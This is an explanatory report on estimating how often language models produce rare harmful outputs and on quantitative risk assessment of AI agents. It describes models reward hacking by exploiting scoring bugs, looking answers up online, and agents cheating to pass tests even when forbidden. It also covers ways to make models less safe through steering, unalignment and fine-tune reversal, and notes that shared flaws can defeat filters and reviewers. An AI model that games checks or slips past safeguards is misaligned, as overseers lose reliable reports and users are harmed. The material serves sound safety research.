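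Language models have no counterpart to the water level in a tank or the time to collision between two cars, which measure how close a system is to failure. The opening words of an answer are an unreliable guide, because an answer can turn harmful after starting with a refusal or stay harmless after starting with "Sure". The ideal measure would be the probability that an unfinished answer will end in failure. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that calculating it requires summing over every possible continuation. The small model GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ possible continuations of ten tokens. Before the first token, this measure equals the failure probability that the analyst is trying to estimate.

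### One prompt, many prompts and the worst prompt

Studies of rare outputs estimate three different quantities:

- **Prompt risk** is the chance that one fixed prompt gets a harmful answer.
- **Average risk** is the chance that a prompt drawn from some distribution gets a harmful answer. The distribution plays the role of an operational profile.
- **Worst-prompt risk** is the highest prompt risk among all the prompts that a large number of users send.

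Two invented models show why the difference matters. In model A, every prompt has a risk of 1 in 20,000. In model B, 1 prompt in 10,000 has a risk of 50% and the rest have none.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer to 100,000 prompts | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Worst-prompt risk among 100,000 prompts | 1 in 20,000 | Almost certainly 50% |

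An attacker who finds one of model B's bad prompts can use it repeatedly. The developer can also find and block such prompts, but model A has no particular prompt to block.

### Random prompts and tiny models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated average risk for the simplest failure, in which the model's next token is one particular token. The model always chose its most likely token, so only the prompts were random. Each prompt token was drawn independently, for example from Spanish text or computer code.

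The models had only one, two or four layers, so Wu and Hilton could run them on 4.3 billion random prompts and measure token probabilities almost exactly. They selected target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs. With so few runs, crude Monte Carlo would usually produce no instances of the target token.

Researchers have tried two approaches to estimating the probability of a rare output. Importance sampling chooses prompts more often if their tokens raise the target output's score. The other approach records the activations (the numbers inside the network) just before the output, splits each set into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines parts from different prompts, so it doesn't have to find a prompt that fails. Recombining the parts from 65,536 prompts gives 4.3 billion artificial cases, but the estimate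 is correct only if the two parts are independent.

Both approaches beat crude Monte Carlo, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But importance sampling fails if it can't find a prompt that triggers the target output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to work out by treating the hash as random.

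### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast worst-prompt risk for far more prompts than they tested. They measured the prompt risk of between 100 and 1,000 prompts and looked at how the highest value grew with the number of prompts n. By their model, which comes from the statistics of extreme values, the logarithm of the highest risk shrinks as a power of n:

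-log r_max(n) = C × n^(-k)

In this invented example, the exponent in the risk halves with every tenfold increase in prompts:

| Prompts | Highest prompt risk | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ | Forecast |

The developer would have seen no prompt with a risk above 1 in 10,000, but should expect one with a risk of 1 in 10 after release. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten riskiest prompts they have tested.

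The method was tested on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and versions of both without safety training, using requests for information about dangerous substances. It forecast the risk from the worst prompt in sets of up to 90,000, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been much larger. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts.

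Most of these tests measured the probability of one sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team correctly predicted whether the highest risk for any prompt would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

The largest extrapolation in these tests was about a thousandfold. A day of ChatGPT use involves nearly 30,000 times as many prompts as the largest test of worst-prompt risk. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold at that scale, but nobody has checked. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same distribution, while real attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail.

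### Sampling from a less safe model

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated prompt risk for 313 harmful requests in five open models. They first gave each model every request 10,000 times. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it sampled tokens at random, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

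To avoid so many runs, they used importance sampling from a less safe version of the same model. They created this version by activation steering, which meant adding a multiple of the difference between the model's average activations on safe and unsafe examples to its activations as it wrote. Strong steering produces more failures but also more unequal importance weights, so they mixed the steered model with the original or switched back to the original after the first few tokens. They chose the settings with the cross-entropy method, which O'Kelly's team had used for cars.

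Suppose a model starts its answer with "Sure" once in 1,000 runs, and one in ten of those answers is harmful, so the prompt's risk of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000. The steered model starts with "Sure" half the time, and half of those answers are harmful, so each harmful answer has the weight (0.001/0.5) × (0.1/0.5) = 0.0004. Because every harmful answer has the same weight, 500 runs of the steered model give as precise an estimate as 1.7 million runs of crude Monte Carlo.

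The weights of real answers vary much more, so the savings are smaller. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than crude Monte Carlo and could estimate risks of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their reference values came from 10,000 crude samples, which would contain only one failure on average at that risk. They also left out requests with no failures in the crude samples, so for a true risk of 1 in 10,000 the remaining reference values are about 58% too high on average. The comparison is therefore convincing for risks around 1 in 100 but not for the rarest ones.

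The team also had another language model, Grok-3, reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. Phi-4's estimated risk for one request was about 1 in a million, but for the most harmful rewording it was 19%. An error of a factor of two in the estimate for a single wording hardly matters compared with a change of that size. Estimating the risk to the public requires many wordings, weighted by how often people use them.

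Yang and colleagues retrain the model's weights instead of steering its activations. They train the model to increase a signal related to the failure, such as the probability of a token that the failure requires, while keeping it close to the original. The program emphasizes closeness more when the importance weights become too unequal. Yang and colleagues need no examples of the failure, whereas Angell and colleagues need some to build and tune the steered model.

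The team tested this method, Iterative Unalignment, on GPT-2 and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion parameters. They chose more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish separately, such as a certain token appearing in the answer. The rarest had a probability of 1 in a billion. For token events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as crude Monte Carlo, with training included.

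This is the strongest check of any method for whole answers, although the events tested were not harmful. The precision is modest. For GPT-2 events in this range, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

### Reversing a safety fine-tune

Fine-tuning is extra training that changes a finished model's behaviour, for instance to make the code it writes more secure. When it works, failures may become too rare to count. An earlier study found no cases of one kind of cheating by an OpenAI model in 2,800 runs. By the 3/n rule, this result excludes only rates above about 1 in 930.

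Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, make such failures common again by reversing the change. They combine the token probabilities of the base model and the fine-tuned model:

log p_α = log p_base + α × (log p_base - log p_tuned) - log Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to -1 gives the fine-tuned model and 0 gives the base model. Positive values move further away from the fine-tune. The procedure is as follows:

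1. Generate answers at several values of α without checking them for failures. How much the token probabilities have changed indicates where failures become common but have not yet levelled off.
2. Choose one value of α in that range, generate about 1,000 answers and check each one.
3. Calculate the failure rate and how fast its logarithm rises with α. This slope is the average, over the failing answers, of how fast the log probability of each one rises.
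4. Extend the line back to 0 and -1. The same answers also provide an importance sampling estimate.

In the main example, Qwen3-8B has to write a line of code that compares two secret values. It fails if it uses an ordinary comparison, because the time the comparison takes can reveal information about the secret. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers failed. If the failure rate rises fivefold for each unit of α, the estimated rate for the fine-tuned model, 5.5 units lower, is about 1 in 58,000. If the true increase is sixfold, the rate is 2.7 times lower, so a small error in the estimated increase has a large effect on the result.

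The estimates were more accurate than this sensitivity suggests, with 37 of 41 within a factor of three of separate direct measurements. The method estimated probabilities as low as about 1 in 100,000, which can take hundreds of thousands of checked answers to measure directly. It requires a base model that still has the failure and a fine-tune that suppressed it, so it gives little information about failures that the fine-tune did not affect.

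### Regrowing and copying unfinished answers

Two other methods draw every word from the original model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique that chemists use to study rare molecular changes. The program cuts a finished text at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version, favouring texts with more extreme scores. It repeats this with different strengths of preference, then combines the results and corrects for the preference.

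One study tested a method for estimating how often a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories would produce one that is very hard to read. The study compared the method with 4.2 million ordinary stories, which took about as much computing. The method estimated probabilities for outcomes orders of magnitude rarer than any that appeared in the ordinary stories.

That also means there were no known values to check the estimates against in this range. When the team doubled the length of the runs, some of the rarest estimates changed by nearly 100%. Yang and colleagues later tried the method on events with known probabilities, and it found none of the events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. The method can have trouble reaching failures that look very different from one another because each step changes only the end of a text.

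Liu and colleagues use weighted ensembles, a method related to multilevel splitting. Huber and Kim introduced weighted ensembles in 1996 for physical simulations. The program generates many answers at once, pausing at intervals to sort the unfinished answers into groups. It then copies answers in groups that have few and removes some from groups that have many, while keeping each group's total weight the same.

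Suppose 100 unfinished answers each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them look as if they might turn harmful. The program makes 50 copies in total of those two, each with a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004, and keeps 50 of the harmless-looking answers, each with a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196. If five of the copies turn out harmful and none of the other answers do, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

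Liu and colleagues sort the answers using the model's activations, which can contain early signs of how an answer will end. They prove that the estimate is correct on average no matter how the program sorts the answers. Poor sorting makes the estimate less precise, since a single failure among the harmless-looking answers would add 2 percentage points in the example. In their experiments on small and large models, the method was more efficient than crude Monte Carlo. Analysts can also reuse the answers if they change their definition of harm, whereas an unsafe model built for the old definition may rarely produce the failures that the new definition includes.

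### Measuring distance inside the network

Activations can also be used to measure how close a model is to failure, as a water level would. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the same small models and single-token failures as Wu and Hilton. The natural distance to such a failure is the gap between the leading token's score and the target token's. They applied adaptive multilevel splitting to the activations instead of the prompts, moving step by step toward activations that produce the target token.

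On this benchmark, importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, and their method avoided this problem. It usually had a smaller error than Wu and Hilton's recombination method when overestimates and underestimates were treated as equally bad. Recombination did better when underestimates were treated as much worse, because it tends to overestimate.

The reference values treated as nearly exact are also imprecise for very rare events. Among 4.3 billion prompts, an event with a probability of 1 in a billion is expected to occur only about four times, so its reference value has a relative standard error of about 48%. A more basic limitation is that the sampler may reach activations that no real text would produce.

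Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, use subset simulation to estimate the average risk when a certain fraction of users are trying to get around a model's safety training. They take activations from Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and score how close each text is to known failures. Since a high score is not the same as a failure, they correct for the difference:

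P(failure) = P(high score) × precision/recall

Precision is the share of high-scoring texts that are failures, and recall is the share of failures that score high. If 2% of texts score high, half of those are failures, and 80% of all failures score high, the failure probability is 0.02 × 0.5/0.8, or 1.25%.

The average error was 2.6% when at least 1 user in 1,000 was hostile, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. If an analyst measures all three quantities on the same texts, the formula always returns the observed failure rate. Close agreement therefore mainly shows how well the simulation estimates the share of high scores. Wang and colleagues expect about a hundredfold saving for a probability of 1 in 100,000, based on the general arithmetic of subset simulation.

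There is also a proven limit on how far the estimate can exceed the true probability. At 95% confidence, the standard form of this limit is 20 times the true probability. The limit does not apply to estimates that are too low, which are usually the more dangerous error.

### Models that outsiders can only query

Most of these methods need more than the model's text:

| Access needed | Studies |
|---|---|
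| Weights or internal activations of the tested model | Wu and Hilton, Angell and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, Parulekar and Liu, Liu and colleagues |
| Activations of a safety classifier | Wang and colleagues |
| Token probabilities | Reichherzer and colleagues (both versions of the model), Jones and colleagues (most tests) |
| Text, including continuations of unfinished answers | Dorman and colleagues |
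| Answers to prompts only | Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* |

Eshra and colleagues treat the model as a complete black box. They draw a random point, use the vocabulary of a second, open model to convert it into a string of tokens, and send the text to the model under test. Subset simulation then moves toward prompts that produce more extreme answers. They tested ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 prompts. If 200 crude Monte Carlo samples produced no failures, they would rule out only failure probabilities above 1.5%.

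Eshra and colleagues studied failures in which answers were far too long or, for the open models, repeated themselves. Length and repetition are easy to measure on a scale, so the test avoids the problem of defining how close an answer is to being harmful. The procedure does not ensure that the prompts resemble what people type, and the results depend on the choice of the second model. The researchers therefore present their probabilities as a common measure for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users will see such answers.

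OpenAI's deployment simulation instead tests models on realistic conversations. Its results are closer to actual use, but Eshra and colleagues note that these results become imprecise for rare events.

### When the judge errs more often than the model

Nobody can read millions of answers, so another language model usually decides which ones are harmful. Let p be the true failure rate, s the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The rate of flagged answers is

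s × p + f × (1 - p)

Suppose 1 answer in 100,000 is harmful. A judge that misses half of the harmful answers makes the estimated rate half as large as it should be, while one that catches them all but also flags 1 harmless answer in 1,000 makes it about 100 times too large. Better sampling doesn't correct either error, because it only makes the estimate of the rate of flagged answers more precise.

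False alarms could affect the finding that most requests eventually get a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B. If the judge wrongly flagged just 1 harmless answer in 10,000, then 63% of requests would have at least one flagged answer in 10,000 attempts, even if the model were perfectly safe. The results for Olmo-3-7B suggest that the judge was more accurate than this, because only 17.9% of requests had a flagged answer. If the false-alarm rate was the same for every request, it was at most about 1 in 50,000, which would explain at most 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points. However, Llama's harmless answers may be harder to judge than Olmo's.

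Importance sampling makes checking easier, because a person can read the few hundred answers that the judge flags. But it can also hide the judge's false alarms on refusals, because a steered model that rarely refuses will rarely trigger them. The importance-sampling estimate may therefore differ from a crude count even if both samples are large.

Researchers can detect some failures without using a language model as a judge. Reichherzer and colleagues use a program that checks the code's structure, and Yang and colleagues test for specified tokens. Angell and colleagues, who rely on a judge, warn that a capable enough model could produce harmful answers that the judge doesn't recognise. Such answers would be missing from both the estimate and the crude count used to check it.

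### Failures that the unsafe model does not produce

A model that fails often is useful for importance sampling only if it fails in the same ways as the original. Yang and colleagues express this in a formula for the variance of an estimate from N samples:

variance/p² = (1/N) × [(1 - r)/r + D/r]

Here r is how often the unsafe model fails, and D measures how much its mix of failures differs from the original model's. D is zero if the two mixes are the same.

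Suppose the model that sometimes says "Sure" has a second, equally likely way to fail, in which it first refuses, then gives the information anyway. The steered model hardly ever refuses, so it fails this way only once in 100,000 runs. A sample of 500 would almost certainly miss these failures, as it did the stopped trucks in the driverless-car example, and the estimate would be half the true risk. In the formula, D is about 6,250, and the variance is five times that of crude Monte Carlo.

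Very unequal weights are the usual warning sign, but they appear only if the sample contains one of the missing failures. D is therefore hardest to estimate when it is largest, as Yang and colleagues point out. Their training signal can cause the same problem if it favours some kinds of failure over others. If it also favours some harmless answers, that does less damage, because it only wastes samples.

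Reichherzer and colleagues saw the effect in their tests. Reweighting the answers was more accurate than extending the line for short pieces of code, which failed in only one way, but it was sometimes wrong by a large factor for whole functions, which failed in several ways. Comparing estimates from two differently built unsafe models would be a useful check, although both estimates may miss the same failure.

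### From single answers to long tasks

The failures described so far occur in single answers or short conversations. Companies increasingly use language models as agents, which may take hundreds of steps to write software or manage files. These steps are not independent, so the error rate per step is not enough to calculate the risk of a whole task. If they were independent, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake at each step would give a 1,000-step task a 9.5% chance of at least one. In practice, an agent that misunderstands its instructions at the start may repeat the mistake throughout, and some disasters require several wrong steps in a row.

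Importance sampling also gets harder as tasks get longer, because the weights spread out with every token, as they do with every choice in simulated traffic. If the unsafe model's probability for each token differs randomly from the original model's, typically by 10%, the weights vary by a factor of about 22,000 after 10,000 tokens, and a few answers determine the estimate. Feng's team avoided this for cars by changing the traffic only at critical moments. Angell and colleagues similarly switch back to the original model after a few tokens, but an agent's critical moment may come hours into a task.

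Weighted ensembles need no unsafe model, so their weights do not spread out in this way. But the program could copy an unfinished task only if it saved the text and the state of every file, website and database that the agent has changed. The outside world is also random in ways that the model's token probabilities do not describe. Angell and colleagues suggest extending their method to conversations by adding a simulated user. The probability would then depend on how realistic that user is, just as the results for driverless cars depend on the simulated traffic.

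## General-purpose AI systems and what simulating their risks would require

A language model's harmful answer causes harm only if someone acts on it, or the model itself acts on it through tools such as a web browser or a payment system, and nobody intervenes in time. A risk assessment of a general-purpose AI system, which does many kinds of work for many kinds of users, has to cover this whole chain of events. In the most developed assessments so far, people estimate each step rather than run the AI system in a simulated world and count the accidents.

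### Rating pathways with a workbook

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns the nuclear method into a framework called PRA for AI. It explains that the usual fault and event trees do not carry over because nobody can divide a neural network into parts that fail separately, the way engineers divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers and combine their failure rates. How the network makes decisions may also change with every round of training or new release.

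The assessors therefore start from a list of the system's features and work through it with a spreadsheet. Take an invented agent that orders medicines for a hospital:

1. The assessors pick one aspect of the system. Aspects come in four categories: capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (the tools, access and settings that let the system act) and impact domains (the people, institutions and ecosystems it could harm). Here they pick the agent's access to the ordering system.
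2. They suppose that this aspect reaches its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask what harm becomes possible. They look for harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something nobody wants, and from incompetence, where it fails at something useful.
3. They write out a risk pathway from the aspect to the harm. The agent confuses two units, orders a tenth of the usual amount of a drug, the pharmacy runs out, and patients go untreated. They can work forward, as in an event tree, or backward, as in a fault tree.
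4. They give the harm a severity level from 1 to 6, using reference points for deaths, economic damage and environmental damage.
5. They give it a likelihood level from 0 to 8. The top level covers odds between 1 in 1 and 1 in 10 over the period assessed, and the bottom one anything rarer than 1 in a trillion. If the agent has a 50% chance of making the error that year, nobody notices in 10% of cases, and a patient then dies in 2%, the likelihood is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02, or 1 in 1,000.
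6. A table converts the two levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.
7. A report card shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects.

Each assessor in a team first makes separate estimates. Those whose estimates differ widely then compare their reasons, and the team uses the highest estimate that remains after the discussion. Taking the highest value prevents an average from hiding a dangerous pathway. But a system with one pathway at level 6 gets the same headline figure as a system with fifty pathways at that level, so a reader also needs the matrix that counts the scenarios.

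Assessors use test results as evidence for single steps in a pathway. If a safety filter failed in 30% of tests, they adjust that figure based on how closely the tests resemble the pathway. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that the assessment's results are subjective and hard to validate. They chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". In 2025, users were testing an early version of the workbook for the first time.

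### Nine cyberattacks and a panel of experts

The nonprofit SaferAI has gone further with numbers, on a narrower subject. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each one they calculated the expected damage per year:

damage = N × m × p × D, with p = Π P(s_i | s_{i-1}, B)

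N is the number of groups that attempt the attack, m is the number of attempts per group per year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage if it does. An attempt succeeds only if every step s_i succeeds. B is the benchmark score of the attackers' AI. With invented values of 100 groups, 20 attempts, a 5% chance of success and $200,000 of damage, the total damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by half, the total rises fivefold, to $101 million.

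A Bayesian network, a diagram of how quantities depend on one another, combines the estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a companion paper, favours such networks over simpler cyber-risk formulas because they show the causes in more detail and can include expert judgement about attackers.

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the factors for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, and nine accepted. With ten factors and five levels of AI capability, a full set was 50 estimates per expert. The experts estimated once, discussed their differences and estimated again. For the other scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. A program then picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from the range that expert considered plausible, calculated the damage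 and repeated the process many times.

With the AI of October 2025, the estimated damage was above the no-AI baseline in seven of the nine scenarios and below it in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Part of the decrease is an artefact of how the program calculates the mean of a quantity, (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the lowest plausible value, m the most likely and b the highest. For example, baseline values of 1, 10 and 100 give a mean of 23.5. A simulated expert who thinks AI makes matters slightly worse, but who gives a narrower range of 1, 12 and 20, lowers the mean to 11.5. Murray and colleagues found that the language model did narrow the ranges in this way.

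The choice of experts mattered more than most of the modelling. The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when factors are multiplied, so three factors that are each 55% too low make the total about 11 times too low. The human and simulated experts' estimates of how much AI increases the total damage differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

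Although this procedure uses Monte Carlo sampling, the AI system enters it only as a benchmark score. More draws give a more precise average of the experts' opinions but no new information about what the AI would do. The same is true of GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, which combines a risk model with a pilot survey from 2025. When respondents considered a world in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled attackers build elite exploits, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

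### What regulators ask for and where specialists disagree

Developers of the most advanced models are now expected to do such work. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which spells out duties under the AI Act, calls on signatories to model and estimate systemic risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that Measure 3.3 of the Code requires "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that there is no consensus on what they are. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it sets no acceptable frequency for such harm. The NRC, by contrast, has a benchmark of less than one core melt per 10,000 reactor-years.

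Jackson and colleagues, who include both Wisakanto and Murray, held a workshop with 22 experts and published the results in September 2026. The participants largely agreed that the field needs several models, not one. They also thought that many current models give only a lower bound on risk, because the scenarios cover a fraction of what could happen. They disagreed, or had no answer, on much of the rest:

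- Some wanted detailed models that show how factors depend on one another. Others doubted that the data justify them and feared a false sense of accuracy.
- There was no agreement on whether fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks or something else suits which risk. Two groups that model the same scenario in different forms may not be able to compare their results.
- They could not settle how often to update a model, although most thought that a new AI model or a new kind of attack should prompt an update.
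- Nobody knew how to validate a model of catastrophes that have not happened.
- Some distrusted language models as stand-ins for experts, since the tool that makes the estimate is the same kind of system as the one under assessment. Others saw no affordable alternative.

Jackson and colleagues also criticise treating factors as independent, which they consider rarely justified. A model with ten factors has 45 pairs that might be related. Suppose there will be either 100 or 300 attacks, each costing either $1 million or $3 million, with even odds for both the number and the cost. If the two are independent, the expected damage is $400 million and the worst combination has a probability of 25%. If there are 300 attacks exactly when each costs $3 million, because attackers strike more often when attacks are more profitable, the figures rise to $500 million and 50%. SaferAI's researchers concede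 the point in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post about their work, but doubt that experts could estimate the dependencies well enough.

A simulation would produce some of these dependencies by itself, as the water level did in the tank. It would need the following:

1. End states that a program can recognise
2. The AI system itself, running as a component
3. Simulated tools, users and institutions for it to act on
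4. An operational profile of its real use
5. Failure rates that change with the context
6. The dependence between copies of the system and between safeguards
7. New estimates after each update
8. Behaviour that carries over from tests to real use
9. Incident data to compare with the results

### Running the agent inside the simulation

The AI system is the easiest component to obtain because the actual software can run in the simulation, whereas a reactor simulation needs code that imitates the reactor. Testers already run AI systems in small simulations, such as the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) "cyber ranges", which are practice networks for testing what AI can do in a cyberattack.

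Cost is a manageable obstacle. To estimate an error rate of 1 in 10,000 tasks to within 10%, crude Monte Carlo needs about a million runs. If each task takes an hour and costs $2, the runs would cost $2 million and take 114 years one after another, or about four days with 10,000 copies running in parallel. The sampling methods for rare outputs of language models could reduce the number of runs, though they lose much of their advantage on long tasks.

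End states are harder because a program can check whether a payment went to the wrong account, but it has no rule for detecting "loss of trust in institutions", the kind of harm that PRA for AI also tries to cover. Even simple checks can go wrong when the agent has an incentive to pass them. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code instead of solving the task. If an agent exploited such a bug in a simulation, the simulation would record failures as successes.

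This problem already affects the inputs to SaferAI's models. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI, examined how models had solved the 40 tasks in Cybench, one of SaferAI's two benchmarks, and identified three cases in which GPT-5 had found the answer online and one in which OpenAI's o3 had. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also warns that cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. AISI's staff include a manual review in every capability evaluation they publish, which is feasible for hundreds of runs but not for a million.

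The simulated surroundings are the weakest component. Programmers can copy a bank or email account, since the copy only has to respond as the real one would. Users, fraud investigators and hospital managers are harder to simulate. Language models could play them, but those that played reactor operators found the right diagnosis too quickly unless a moderator restrained them. Attackers and defenders also adapt to each other, and a standard Bayesian network can't represent such a loop. Jackson and colleagues mention agent-based models, which simulate many interacting parties, as one option, but these would still need data on how people react.

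For now, an analyst could simulate the agent up to the moment it does something harmful and use expert judgement to estimate the consequences. Nuclear analysts do something similar when they multiply a simulation's result by a probability from a static tree.

### From a cheating rate to a risk

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI safety tests that includes 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the company pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were at 4.1%, Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

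These differences are large enough to guide a buyer. To turn 0.8% into a risk estimate, an analyst also needs to know how often real tasks offer a chance to cheat and how often cheating does serious damage. Suppose a company gives the agent 10,000 tasks a day.

| | Pessimistic guess | Optimistic guess |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that offer a chance to cheat | 10% | 1% |
| Cheating rate when there is a chance | 0.8% | 0.8% |
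| Cheating that causes a serious loss | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Serious losses | 3 a year | 1 in 340 years |

Both columns use the same measured rate, but the risk differs by a factor of 1,000. Gray Swan argues in a report, quoted by TechRadar in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that the rate should be very close to zero because agents have many chances a day to act dishonestly. Gray Swan is right that dishonest acts would be frequent, with eight a day in the pessimistic column, but its argument doesn't establish how many of them matter.

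An average over 25 scenarios also doesn't show which scenarios the failures came from. The average would be 0.8% if the agent cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others. A customer whose work resembles that scenario would then face a rate 25 times the published one. Even if Gray Swan had drawn its scenarios at random from real work, a type of situation that makes up 5% of that work would have a 28% chance of being absent from all 25.

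The measured rate of cheating depends heavily on the choice of tasks. A second benchmark, CheatBench from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, puts Opus 5.5 at 11% instead of 4.1%, as IT Brew reports in *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Mantas Mazeika, a CheatBench co-author, says that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. Task difficulty also matters. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure*, a small study of four models, found that agents given an impossible programming task often cheated to pass the tests, even when the instructions forbade it.

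So an agent's failure rate depends on its mix of tasks. If it cheats on 1% of ordinary tasks and 50% of impossible ones, its overall rate is 2% when 2% of its tasks are impossible and 5.9% when 10% are. A simulation could calculate this rate for any mix, but knowing the real mix requires records of real use, which developers have and outside assessors mostly lack.

### An agent with two safeguards

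Safeguards can prevent most of an agent's errors from doing harm, provided they don't fail together. Suppose an agent makes a harmful error in 1 of 10,000 tasks. An automatic filter misses 1% of these errors, and a reviewer misses 10% of those that get through the filter. At a million tasks a day, there are 100 harmful errors. If the safeguards fail independently, the number of harms is

100 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1 a day, or one every ten days.

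Now suppose that 5% of the errors defeat both safeguards for one shared reason, such as a false belief that the agent, the filter and the reviewer all got from the same document. The number becomes

5 + 95 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 5.1 a day,

about 50 times as many. This is a common-cause failure, like that of Ariane 5's two computers. Making the filter ten times better would now prevent fewer than one harm in ten days.

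The filter misses nearly 6% of errors in this second case, so its makers must have measured the 1% on errors of other kinds. If it missed only 1% of the actual mix of errors, there would be no more than one harm a day, even if the reviewer missed every error the filter did. Testing a safeguard on realistic errors therefore protects against some of the damage from a shared cause, even if nobody has identified the cause.

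The company's own records would hardly reveal the problem:

| Per day | Independent | 5% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Errors stopped by the filter | 99 | 94 |
| Errors stopped by the reviewer | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Harms | 0.1 | 5.1 |

Nobody knows the true number of errors, so 94 looks as good as 99. A random audit would have to examine almost 200,000 tasks, on average, to find one harm. The company could plant known errors to see whether both safeguards catch them, but it would have to know which kinds to plant. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that models from different companies often share weaknesses, which limits the benefit of using a reviewer model from another developer.

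Copies of the agent can also fail together. An average of 5.1 harms a day is about 1,860 a year, which might be spread evenly or might nearly all happen on the day a faulty update reaches every copy. The expected number is the same in both cases, but a hospital or a bank may cope with five errors a day and not with 1,800 at once. A simulation that runs each copy separately and adds up the results would miss this risk.

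### New versions and recognised tests

Estimates for AI systems go out of date quickly. SaferAI's "state of the art" is more than a year old, and GovAI ran its survey before Claude Mythos was released. IT Brew reports that the best agent's success rate on one set of freelance jobs used by the Center for AI Safety rose from 2.5% to about 20% in a year. Wisakanto and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance what will trigger a new assessment, such as a major update or a newly discovered weakness, and to make one person responsible for starting it.

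After an update, the pathways, the cost of an error and the simulated bank stay much the same. Analysts have to remeasure the agent's error rate and its overlap with the safeguards, because clean tests of one version do not count for the next. The profile also changes, since people give better agents more to do. If an update halves the error rate and use grows tenfold, the number of errors rises fivefold.

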